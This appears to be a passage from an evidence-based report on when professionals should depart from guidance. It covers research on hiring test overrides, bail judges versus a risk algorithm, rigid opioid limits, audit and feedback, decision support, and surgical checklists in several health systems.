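When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers they hired stayed 6% to 7% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same workplace. If managers made exceptions only because they had spotted something the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Workplaces with high exception rates also gained less from the test. Where the rate was one standard deviation above average, testing lengthened employment by only about 9%.

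Hoffman and colleagues also followed applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance. Managers also did not seem to be trading length of service for productivity. In the six firms that could supply figures, workers hired by managers who made many exceptions produced no more per hour than those hired by managers who made fewer.

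The firms did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because the best applicants turned the job down. The pattern persisted when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, which makes this explanation less likely. The work was also simple, and judgement may be worth more in hiring for complex jobs. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The study compares managers with one another and does not estimate what share of them beat the test.

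### The judges who beat the algorithm

Research on bail judges provides such an estimate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges had to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again. This single, measurable aim makes their decisions easier to score than departures from sentencing guidelines, where a judge may be pursuing several legitimate purposes.

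An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A strict judge can keep misconduct down by jailing more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, lowest risk first. But the algorithm would have released some people the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Because the court's rota in effect assigned cases at random, every judge received similar defendants. The researchers could then compare misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges, some of whom released nearly everyone, and project what would have happened if all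 defendants below a given risk score had gone free.

On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among the defendants they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so it is much less certain than the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm.

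The other 10%, or about six judges, beat the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm for defendants who looked similar on paper and about as often as the other judges did, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates.

The skilled judges differed from the less skilled ones mainly in how they used information that the algorithm left out. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an address in another state. They became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another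 defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The skilled judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, and less likely to demand money for release.

These contrasts suggest what to teach, but they do not prove that teaching it would work. Most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the top 10% reliably, so a court that wanted to give its best judges more freedom would need many more cases from each judge.

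Other professionals may have better reasons to override. These judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the framework didn't account for. A doctor who has treated a patient for years has a much better chance. Yet many of the doctors in the anticoagulant study had continuing relationships with their patients, and their choices were no better than random.

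Pressure to comply may not improve results either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates barely changed. A brief rise in adherence to one type of recommendation is a poor test of full adherence, but it does show that following recommendations more often doesn't necessarily improve outcomes.

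### When advice on opioids became a fixed limit

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It recommended that doctors weigh the risks and benefits carefully before increasing a daily dose above the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine, and avoid increasing it above 90. Some states turned this advice into strict dose limits, a few as low as 30 milligrams, according to *Toward Safer Opioid Prescribing in HIV care (TOWER)*.

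A dose ceiling applies to patients who already take more than the limit, while advice about raising a dose does not. A summary can easily lose this difference. *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, for example, describes the same guideline as advising doctors to avoid daily doses of 90 milligrams or higher.

About half of US states passed laws limiting a first opioid prescription for acute pain to seven days or less, and many insurers and pharmacies introduced similar policies. CDC (2022) notes that these laws and policies appeared to reflect the guideline's recommendations, although the guideline was not intended to lead to them.

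The guideline recommended reducing doses slowly, by roughly 10% a week and possibly less for long-term users. A doctor who abruptly stopped a patient's opioids to satisfy a dose limit therefore departed from the guideline, even if an auditor who checked only the final dose would have recorded adherence. *Patient Perspectives on Improving Patient-Provider Relationships and Provider Communication During Opioid Tapering* explains that, after reports of harm, the guideline's writers clarified that the evidence did not support abrupt discontinuation.

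The harms included untreated pain, acute withdrawal and psychological distress, which in some cases led to suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *Prescribing Opioids for Pain* attributes them partly to inflexible use of the dose and duration thresholds. The number of patients harmed this way is uncertain. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* followed 199,836 people on stable long-term opioid treatment and found slightly more overdoses and suicides when doctors tapered the dose than when they left it unchanged. It found no significant difference for abrupt discontinuation, but this does not establish that stopping suddenly is safe. The study compared treatments, not policies, so it cannot show how many tapers resulted from rigid limits.

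The guideline also seems to have had some of its intended effect, since high-dose prescribing fell faster after its release. A fixed limit can prevent many careless prescriptions and still be wrong for a patient who is stable on a high dose. In the override calculation, such a limit prevents the 60 useful overrides along with the 90 wrongful ones. That is better overall if all mistakes are equally serious, but it may be worse when a missed exception can end in suicide.

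CDC's 2022 revision put much more emphasis on flexible care. On its summary page, CDC calls the text "recommendations only" and says it does not replace clinical judgement. Healio's *CDC updates clinical guidance on prescribing opioids for pain* (2022) reports that the agency also warned against using the text as an inflexible policy or law. These statements may help a doctor justify an exception, but the state laws remain in force until legislators change them.

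### What a record of departures must contain

An organisation that wants to learn from departures needs more than a count of them. For each case, the record should contain:

- the recommendation, the version of the guidance and whether the practitioner saw it, to separate overrides from oversights;
- what the practitioner did instead;
- the specific fact that justified the override, entered before anyone knows the outcome;
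- what the practitioner expected to happen under each option;
- what did happen, checked after a fixed period by someone who does not know whether the practitioner followed the guidance.

The reason for a departure has to be specific enough to test. "Clinical judgement" is too vague, but if the reason given is "two falls in the past month", a reviewer can find similar patients and compare how they fared with and without the drug.

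The organisation must keep the same details for cases in which practitioners followed the guidance. A file of overrides can show how many turned out well, but it omits the exceptions that practitioners missed. In the worked example, it would contain the expert's 150 overrides but none of the 40 cases in which the expert wrongly followed the rule.

Even complete records don't show what would have happened under the other choice. If a patient receives no anticoagulant and has no stroke, the clinician may have been right to make an exception, or the patient may have been lucky. Reviewers can best address this by comparing practitioners who receive similar cases, ideally because a rota assigns them, as in the bail study. Where cases differ, reviewers have to adjust for the differences and treat the result with more caution.

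Reviewers should also avoid judging individuals on a few cases. Someone whose overrides are no better than coin tosses still has about a 25% chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right. Pooling practitioners' records by the reason given for the override is usually more informative. If practitioners repeatedly cite the same fact and do better by acting on it, the committee should write that exception into the guidance. If they do worse, the committee should tell them so and give the figures.

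## Measures that raise adherence

The best-tested ways to raise adherence among doctors typically add 3 to 7 percentage points. They include feedback, computer prompts, comparison with colleagues and requests for a written reason, all of which leave the final decision with the doctor. A few programmes gained 20 points or more, but researchers cannot yet predict which programmes will achieve this.

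### What a six-point gain achieves

If doctors follow a recommendation in 55% of 1,000 eligible cases, they depart from it in 450. Raising adherence by 6 percentage points would mean that 60 more patients receive the recommended care, reducing departures by 13% to 390. A gain of 2.7 points would reduce them to 423. Reaching 90% adherence would take a gain of 35 points, almost six times as large as the 6-point gain.

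Giving 60 more patients the recommended care may be well worth the effort if the recommendation is to vaccinate or to screen for cancer, but not if it has little effect on how patients fare. Some of the 450 departures will have been sound. If 50 were, and the new measure reduces sound and unsound departures in the same proportion, about 7 of the 60 additional cases counted as successes will be ones in which the doctor should have departed from the recommendation. A measure that makes doctors think about the individual patient may preserve more sound departures than one that rewards a higher score.

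### Audit and feedback

Audit and feedback means measuring practitioners' work against a standard and showing them the result. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, explain that it assumes auditors can measure care accurately and quickly, and that professionals who learn of a gap will try to close it. Feedback can fail if a doctor is satisfied with figures that fall short of the standard, or if she is dissatisfied but cannot work out what to change.

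The main evidence is *Audit and feedback*, a 2025 review by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues for Cochrane, which compiles health care research. It covers 292 randomised trials, most of them involving physicians. In the 177 that compared feedback with a control group on yes-or-no measures of practice, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points and the pooled mean was 6.2 (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

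The mean gain is higher than the median mainly because the results are skewed. At least a quarter of the 558 results showed no improvement, while the top quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more, which raise the mean but barely affect the median. The skew may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewers also gave larger trials more weight in the pooled mean and allowed for trials that reported several outcomes. A single clinic can plan for a gain of about 3 points, though it may see none. A health service that runs feedback in hundreds of clinics can use 6 points to estimate the average gain.

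Feedback worked better when adherence was initially low. It also worked better when it gave practitioners their own results instead of their team's, compared them with top performers or a benchmark, involved a respected local colleague, allowed discussion and included a plan of action. Comparing practitioners with the average of all colleagues made no significant difference, perhaps because about half the staff learn that they are already at or above average.

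Most of these findings come from comparing trials that also differed in other ways. Trials that directly tested one design against another support two of the choices: comparing practitioners with their peers, and helping them identify the most important cases to act on. To the reviewers' surprise, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Organisers may simply repeat feedback more often where a problem is hard to fix, so this result is a poor reason to stop after one round.

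The largest gains usually involved more than a feedback report. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in eight rural Kenyan hospitals, all of which received guidelines, training and feedback. One group received written feedback, while the other received face-to-face feedback, supervision and help from a local facilitator. After 18 months, staff in the second group gave the recommended first dose of quinine in 91.9% of cases, compared with 66.7% in the first. They prescribed adequate fluids for severe dehydration in 67.2% of cases, compared with 40.6%. Because the trial included only eight hospitals and the groups differed in several ways, it cannot show how much the face-to-face feedback itself contributed.

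For such measures to work, practitioners also need to control the result. In a trial at 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, England, a package of feedback, educational visits and computer support reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. The package had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which also depend on what patients do.

High-risk prescribing fell by 2 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 28%, and summaries often give only the larger number. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, found that feedback reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions by 23% in relative terms. If doctors prescribed antibiotics in 20% of cases that did not need them, a cut of that size would lower the rate by 4.6 percentage points, to 15.4%.

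Doctors who receive poor audit results tend to reply that their patients are different, that the data are inadequate or that they do not know how to do better. The first two objections are sometimes correct, because audit data often miss differences between patients. Feedback can also lead people to neglect unmeasured care or to improve the figures without improving the work. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which endoscopists who received feedback improved their figures but not their work.

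Practitioners lose little autonomy when they alone see their adherence figures and decide what to do about them. They lose more when managers also use these figures to judge them, which gives them more reason to dispute or manipulate the figures.

### Reminders and computer prompts

Unlike feedback, which describes a pattern after the event, a prompt appears while a clinician is deciding about a particular patient. Hospitals and clinics usually deliver prompts through decision support, software in the patient's electronic record that recommends a test, drug or other step.

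*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. Decision support increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The gain was 4.4 points for prescribing, 5.9 for vaccination and 6.8 for ordering tests. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so a gain of 5.8 points would still leave more than half without it.

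Results varied widely, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points. Gains were 4.4 points larger when the system let doctors carry out the recommendation from the same screen. They were 4.8 points larger when it required a reason for declining the recommendation, though the confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.1 to 9.6. Trials in children's care had much larger effects, for unclear reasons. None of the features explained much of the variation, and Kwan and colleagues concluded that achieving a worthwhile gain still largely takes trial and error.

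One likely limit is alert fatigue, in which staff see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. A doctor who has dismissed 19 irrelevant alerts will probably dismiss the twentieth, even if it matters. Only 17 of the 122 trials used systems designed or delivered with alert fatigue in mind. Gains were slightly larger in those trials than in the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so they provide little evidence on how to prevent alert fatigue.

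Many clinicians do not use decision support software at all. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of systems that clinicians were free to ignore, and found that clinicians used them in 34.2% of possible cases. Only about one in eight otherwise suitable studies reported the rate of use, and studies that found low use may have been less likely to report it. Use was higher where developers had checked that the patient data behind the advice were available and accurate, and where they had addressed other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the price of a drug.

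A prompt that the software can show at the right moment suits a step that staff forget, but not one they have decided against. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who chooses a powerful antibiotic because they worry that a very sick patient will get worse. A reminder about the drug's approved uses does not address that worry.

A prompt that the doctor can close with one click reduces autonomy only slightly, but the interruption takes time from every patient, including those for whom the advice is wrong. An organisation should therefore review any alert that staff nearly always override. The alert may be badly targeted, or staff may be ignoring good advice, and checking a sample of cases can usually show which.

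### Education and respected colleagues

Education restricts a professional's autonomy the least, since it offers only information and argument. It can work only if the practitioner lacks knowledge or skills. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a large US trial on antibiotics, criticises earlier programmes for assuming that doctors prescribe needlessly because they do not know the guidelines.

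The effect of education is also hard to judge from trials of other measures, because organisers so often include it. In the Cochrane review of feedback, 56% of the study groups also received some education. Part of the gain from a programme described only as feedback may therefore come from teaching.

A doctor who distrusts a report from head office may accept the same figures from a local colleague whom she knows and whose work she admires. The Cochrane reviewers found that feedback had larger effects when it involved a local champion who already had a relationship with the recipient. This comparison does not isolate the champion's contribution, but it fits the credibility problem that Ivers and Foy describe.

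Using local champions takes more work than sending a circular, because somebody has to find them, give them time and replace them when they leave. Their influence also depends on what they think of the guidance, so a respected surgeon who privately thinks a checklist is pointless would be a poor choice.

The short written case described earlier can show whether staff lack knowledge, and so whether education is worth paying for.

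### Peer comparison and written reasons

The US antibiotic trial tested three measures on 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians had received education about the guidelines. The patients had colds, acute bronchitis, influenza or similar infections for which antibiotics are inappropriate, so every antibiotic prescription counted as a departure from the guidelines.

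The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the measures for 18 months:

- **Suggested alternatives:** the computer offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Written justification:** the computer asked the clinician to type a reason for prescribing an antibiotic, which went into the patient's record.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers.

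CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports on a follow-up that tracked prescribing for a year after the measures stopped. The table shows the share of visits at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic.

| Group | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls, in points (95% interval) | A year after the measures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
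| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) | 6.3% |

Prescribing among the controls almost halved. Education, a long-term decline in prescribing and awareness of being in a study may all have contributed. Without a control group, a hospital that introduced the written justification prompt would have credited it with the whole 18-point fall, when the prompt's own effect was about 7 points.

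Written justification and peer comparison both produced statistically significant improvements. The effect of suggested alternatives was not statistically significant, although the estimate was almost as large as that for peer comparison. The trial is therefore better evidence that the first two measures work than that the third does not work.

A smaller pilot of the same three measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of them significantly affected such prescribing. The rate among all clinicians in the pilot fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, which left little room for differences between groups.

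The gains faded after the large trial ended. Over the following year, according to the follow-up study, prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% and was no longer significantly below the control rate. In the peer comparison group, it rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the control rate. But that group had started the trial about 4 points lower than the controls, so the 5.5-point gap at the end of the follow-up year exaggerates the lasting effect.

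The researchers suggested that clinicians would quickly notice when a computer prompt disappeared, but might not notice when a monthly email stopped. Peer comparison may also have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the follow-up did not test them. The clinicians were volunteers from selected clinics, and less willing staff might resent a ranking more.

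Asking professionals to explain a departure from guidance leaves them free to depart, because nobody has to approve the explanation. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review of measures based on social norms, describes a pilot of such a prompt. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of the listed diagnoses, the computer displayed a summary of the guideline and a box for explaining the order. Other clinicians could read the explanation in the record. If the clinician left the box blank, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." A clinician who cancelled the order did not have to write anything. The prompt did not appear for patients whose chronic conditions exempted them from the guideline.

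A clinician with a good reason for departing from the guidance could enter it in a sentence and carry on. One who prescribed out of habit had to notice the habit and either defend it or visibly leave the reason blank. Both kinds of departure require the same small step, but being asked for a reason should discourage more of the bad ones, because they are harder to explain. The trial counted prescriptions and did not test whether bad departures fell more than good ones.

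Clinicians can get around the system by typing "clinical judgement" every time or by recording a diagnosis that doesn't trigger the prompt. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the reasons entered and check whether the recorded diagnoses have shifted.

Ivers and Foy describe a more demanding version in 25 hospitals that provided primary care in rural China. Managers identified the 10% of doctors who prescribed the most antibiotics and asked them at monthly meetings why they had not followed the guidelines. Antibiotic prescribing for children with colds and similar infections fell from 82% to 40% within six months, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% under usual care. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 29 percentage points. Few organisations should expect a similar gain, because prescribing started at a very high rate and the programme also trained doctors and educated the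 children's caregivers. Questioning doctors in front of colleagues also puts far more pressure on them than a text box does.

### A share in control

Letting professionals adjust a recommendation may make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecast if they could alter it slightly. This is promising for numerical guidance, where allowing a small adjustment gives the practitioner some control and limits the harm from a mistaken change. If a dose calculator recommends 40 milligrams and a doctor may change it by up to 10%, a mistake moves the dose by at most 4 milligrams. Most safety guidance, however, tells people whether to do something, such as abandon a landing, which leaves no room for a small adjustment.

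Willingness to use a forecast also differs from adherence at work over several years. Hospitals often try to give staff some control by adapting national guidelines locally. The nearest field evidence is on tailoring, which means choosing measures to address the obstacles in a particular workplace and may leave the guideline itself unchanged.

*Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (McHugh, Riordan and colleagues, 2026), a Cochrane review of 79 trials, found that tailored measures probably work slightly better than untailored ones. The odds of following the guidance were about 50% higher with tailored measures (odds ratio 1.49, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.75), which would raise a 55% adherence rate to about 65%.

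That 10-point gain looks bigger than the effect of audit and feedback largely because it was converted from an odds ratio. The Cochrane review of feedback reports a pooled mean gain of 6.2 points, but its odds ratio of 1.47 would give about 9 points from the same starting rate. Tailored measures had a lower odds ratio when compared with doing nothing (1.34) than when compared with another programme. One would expect the reverse if the two sets of trials were alike. Because the two figures come from different trials, they are a weak guide to how much tailoring adds.

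Neither result shows that people follow guidance more because they helped write it. The Cochrane review of feedback looked at a related form of participation, letting recipients help develop their own action plans, and found no significant effect. Participation may still help in other ways, for instance by revealing that a recommendation needs equipment the ward does not have.

Local adaptation can also raise measured adherence by weakening the guidance. If a hospital changes "within one hour" to "within three hours", its adherence rate may rise without any patient receiving treatment sooner. To detect this, the hospital should keep measuring adherence to the original text and record the reason for every change. Where the committee has evidence for a local exception, lower adherence to the original text may be acceptable.

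### Payment and penalties

Feedback relies on professionals' wish to do good work. Payment adds a financial motive, as in the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays general practices according to their scores on a set of indicators. The effect of payment is harder to isolate than that of a prompt or an email, because payment schemes are often introduced alongside better records, more staff and closer attention from managers.

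The effect of accountability schemes that do not rely on payment is also hard to isolate. The US health service for veterans introduced closer measurement and clear lines of accountability in the mid-1990s, as part of a wider reorganisation. According to Ivers and Foy, its patients were receiving better care than a national sample within five years, with the largest differences in areas the service actively monitored. This suggests that accountability can help, but managers may have concentrated on whatever they were measuring, and the comparison cannot show how much any single part of the reform achieved.

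Paying for a higher adherence rate rewards both better care and records that only look better. In the earlier aspirin example, counting exceptions more generously raised the score without changing any patient's treatment. An organisation that pays for adherence therefore needs independent checks on exceptions and on a sample of the cases recorded as successes.

Penalties restrict autonomy more than other measures do. Aviation offers little evidence on whether they work, because airlines so seldom enforce the rule to go around. Strict enforcement can also lead people to obey a rule when they should not, as happened with fixed limits on opioid doses.

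A penalty is easiest to justify for a step that has very few valid exceptions, that the practitioner fully controls and that an auditor can verify. Even then, it should apply only to unexplained departures. If staff are penalised despite honestly recording a specific reason, they will learn to hide their reasons.

### Whether effects add up

Many of the feedback trials already included other measures, so adding the published gains from feedback and decision support to get 12 points would count some effects twice.

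Some evidence suggests that combined measures work better. In the Cochrane review, programmes that added more measures to feedback had larger effects. The antibiotic trial found no significant interaction between its three measures, meaning there was no clear sign that they strengthened or weakened each other. With only 47 practices, it could have missed a moderate interaction in either direction.

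A second measure also has fewer departures left to prevent. In the example of 1,000 cases, the first measure reduced departures from 450 to 390. If the second prevents the same proportion of the remaining departures, 338 will be left, for a combined gain of 11.2 points rather than 12. The gain will be smaller if both measures influence the same people, and larger if each removes a different obstacle. For example, staff who forget to use test kits may benefit little from being supplied with them, and a prompt may do nothing for staff who have none.

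Each additional report or alert also takes up professionals' time and attention, so adding one can reduce the effect of those already in place. An organisation should be able to say which separate cause of departure from the framework each new measure addresses.

### Choosing a measure

The table lists each measure's tested effect and how much it limits autonomy. The limit on autonomy is a judgement and depends on how an organisation uses the measure. The effects come from different trials with different starting rates, so small differences between rows do not show which measure is better.

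| Measure | Tested gain in points | Cost to autonomy | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Seldom tested separately in the trials above | Very low | Staff do not know the guidance or lack a skill |
| Audit and feedback | Median 2.7, mean 6.2 | Low if the results stay private | Adherence is low, and staff control the result |
| Decision support | 5.8 | Low, but it interrupts work | Staff agree but forget, and a computer can recognise the right moment |
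| Peer comparison | 5.2 in the antibiotic trial | Moderate, because it puts reputation at stake | Staff have similar cases, and their rates differ |
| Written justification | 7.0 in the antibiotic trial | Moderate, because departures become visible | Staff know the guidance but depart from it out of habit |
| Small permitted adjustments | No field estimate | Negative: staff gain some control | The recommendation is a number or a range |
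| Payment | Hard to separate from other changes | Moderate to high | Extra care costs money, and auditors can check the records |
| Penalties | Hard to separate from other changes | Very high | Exceptions are rare, and auditors can verify the step |

Managers should fix shortages of equipment or staff before trying any of these measures. It is then sensible to start with the measure that addresses the main cause of nonadherence and takes away the least autonomy. Introducing it first in a randomly chosen half of the units provides a control group at little extra cost. Managers should decide beforehand how large a gain in adherence would justify keeping the measure, and should keep tracking adherence after it ends.

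## Whether recorded adherence makes work safer

A high rate of recorded adherence does not by itself show that work has become safer. Deaths after surgery fell by almost half in eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist with training and close support. Hospitals in Ontario, Canada, reported using checklists in at least 98% of operations, but deaths there did not fall significantly. Chemical companies in a voluntary safety programme cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. In cases like the last two, staff may have recorded steps they did not take, or the steps may have made little difference.

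### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the count of sponges. The team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

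The researchers also recorded whether staff carried out six important safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Outcomes improved greatly even though staff still missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients.

A single adherence score can be a poor guide to safety in individual hospitals. In one lower-income hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Its score for completing all six steps was 0% both times because staff always missed at least one of the other steps. In a high-income hospital, the score barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps cannot explain that improvement. Team briefings, which the checklist also required but the researchers could not measure, may have helped.

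The study had no control group, but it lasted less than a year, and a general trend is unlikely to cut complications by a third in that time. However, the hospitals received much more than a checklist. Each had a local leader and the support of its managers, and the researchers visited every site. Before the checklist was introduced, the researchers also told the local leaders about weaknesses in their hospital's care, which is a form of audit and feedback.

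Staff knew they were in a study, so the Hawthorne effect may also have contributed. The improvement remained significant after the researchers allowed for whether a data collector was in the operating room. This makes it less likely that staff were performing for the observer, but they may still have been more careful throughout the study.

### Near-complete use in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months after.

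| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Evidence of use | All six measured steps done for 56.7% of patients | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations |
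| Outpatient procedures | About 10% | About 61% |

The studies covered different operations and recorded complications differently, so the changes are more comparable than the levels.

Sample size cannot explain why Ontario failed to match the earlier result. If deaths had fallen in the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, Ontario's rate would have dropped to about 0.38%, which a study of this size would easily have detected. A smaller benefit is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the observed fall was real, it amounts to about six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, which would be a worthwhile benefit from a short conversation.

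Lack of time for the checklists to take effect is also a weak explanation. The second measurement period began three months after each hospital introduced its checklist, and longer and shorter periods gave similar results. These periods could still have been too short to show a benefit that takes years to develop.

Hurried adoption is a more plausible explanation. Of the 101 hospitals, 37 started using a checklist in April 2010, just before public reporting began, and the province did not require formal team training. However, 97 hospitals ran some kind of special programme or staff education, and early adopters, who were presumably more enthusiastic, did no better than late ones.

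It is also unclear how often Ontario's surgical teams performed the checklist properly. Each hospital typically chose a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to decide whether staff had completed it. The hospital published the result under its own name, so it had a reason to prefer a high figure. Dr. Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health raised this objection in an editorial on the study, which The Hospitalist reported under the title *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

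The Ontario rate counted only whether staff had used a checklist, so a hospital could honestly report 98% even if its teams rushed or skipped several items. A rate of 98% would be particularly hard to believe if it meant that teams completed every item. If lapses were independent, teams would have to perform each of the 19 items about 99.9% of the time to complete them all in 98% of operations.

The checklist may also do less in hospitals that already work safely. Haynes and colleagues found that the death rate in their four high-income hospitals fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the overall fall came from the lower-income hospitals, where the rate dropped from 2.1% to 1.0%. Ontario's hospitals are more like the high-income group, so expecting them to halve their death rate was probably unrealistic.

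The eight-hospital study therefore probably overstates what a checklist can achieve in ordinary use. Nobody independently measured what Ontario's surgical teams did, so the results there do not show how much of the shortfall came from poor use of the checklist and how much from its limited effect.

### How completely teams perform the checklist

Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that did measure completion. After the checklist became mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients with a fully completed checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients treated before its introduction. The odds were no lower for patients with a partly completed checklist, and were 57% higher for those with none.

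A checklist is unlikely to prevent three quarters of surgical deaths, so this is weaker evidence that complete use saves lives than it appears. Staff may have had less time to complete the checklist for the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, a study of urgent bowel surgery, notes that some health workers object to using the checklist in urgent cases because it might delay the operation. A checklist with no effect would still appear to save lives if staff completed it mainly for low-risk patients.

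A fair test would compare patients with the same risk, or randomly choose which operating teams receive help to complete the checklist. Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown that the checklist works. They added that most studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or a broader safety system.

Other studies have produced mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study of 6,935 patients in which staff received training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before the checklist and 1.0% after it. Wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall infection rate barely changed, so reporting only the bowel surgery result would exaggerate the improvement.

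### Bloodstream infections in Michigan and England

Intensive-care patients often have a central venous catheter, a tube in a large vein that can let bacteria into the blood. In 2006, Pronovost and colleagues reported on a Michigan programme to prevent these infections. The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, according to the abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

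England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with the Matching Michigan programme, which copied the technical measures and the efforts to change staff behaviour. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infections in adult units fell by 60%. The fall in Michigan was larger, at 82%.

The English result is hard to attribute to the programme alone, because other changes were taking place across the health system. If infections were already falling by a quarter each year, a unit that started with 100 infections would have about 56 after two years without the programme. If it had 40 instead, the programme could account for 16 of the 60 fewer infections. Comparing units that joined early with those still waiting to join would help separate the programme's effect from the trend.

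Staff commitment could also have affected the result, since the programme depended on people changing how they worked. A national average may combine units that transformed their practice with units that only sent in the forms. To find out whether commitment mattered, researchers would need to observe individual units and compare what they saw with each unit's infection rate.

Outcome figures can also mislead. English units differed substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections, even if its patients have just as many. Infection rates are therefore a useful check on adherence only if units look for infections in the same way throughout. Deaths are much harder to miscount, but they are rarer and have many causes other than infection.

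### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

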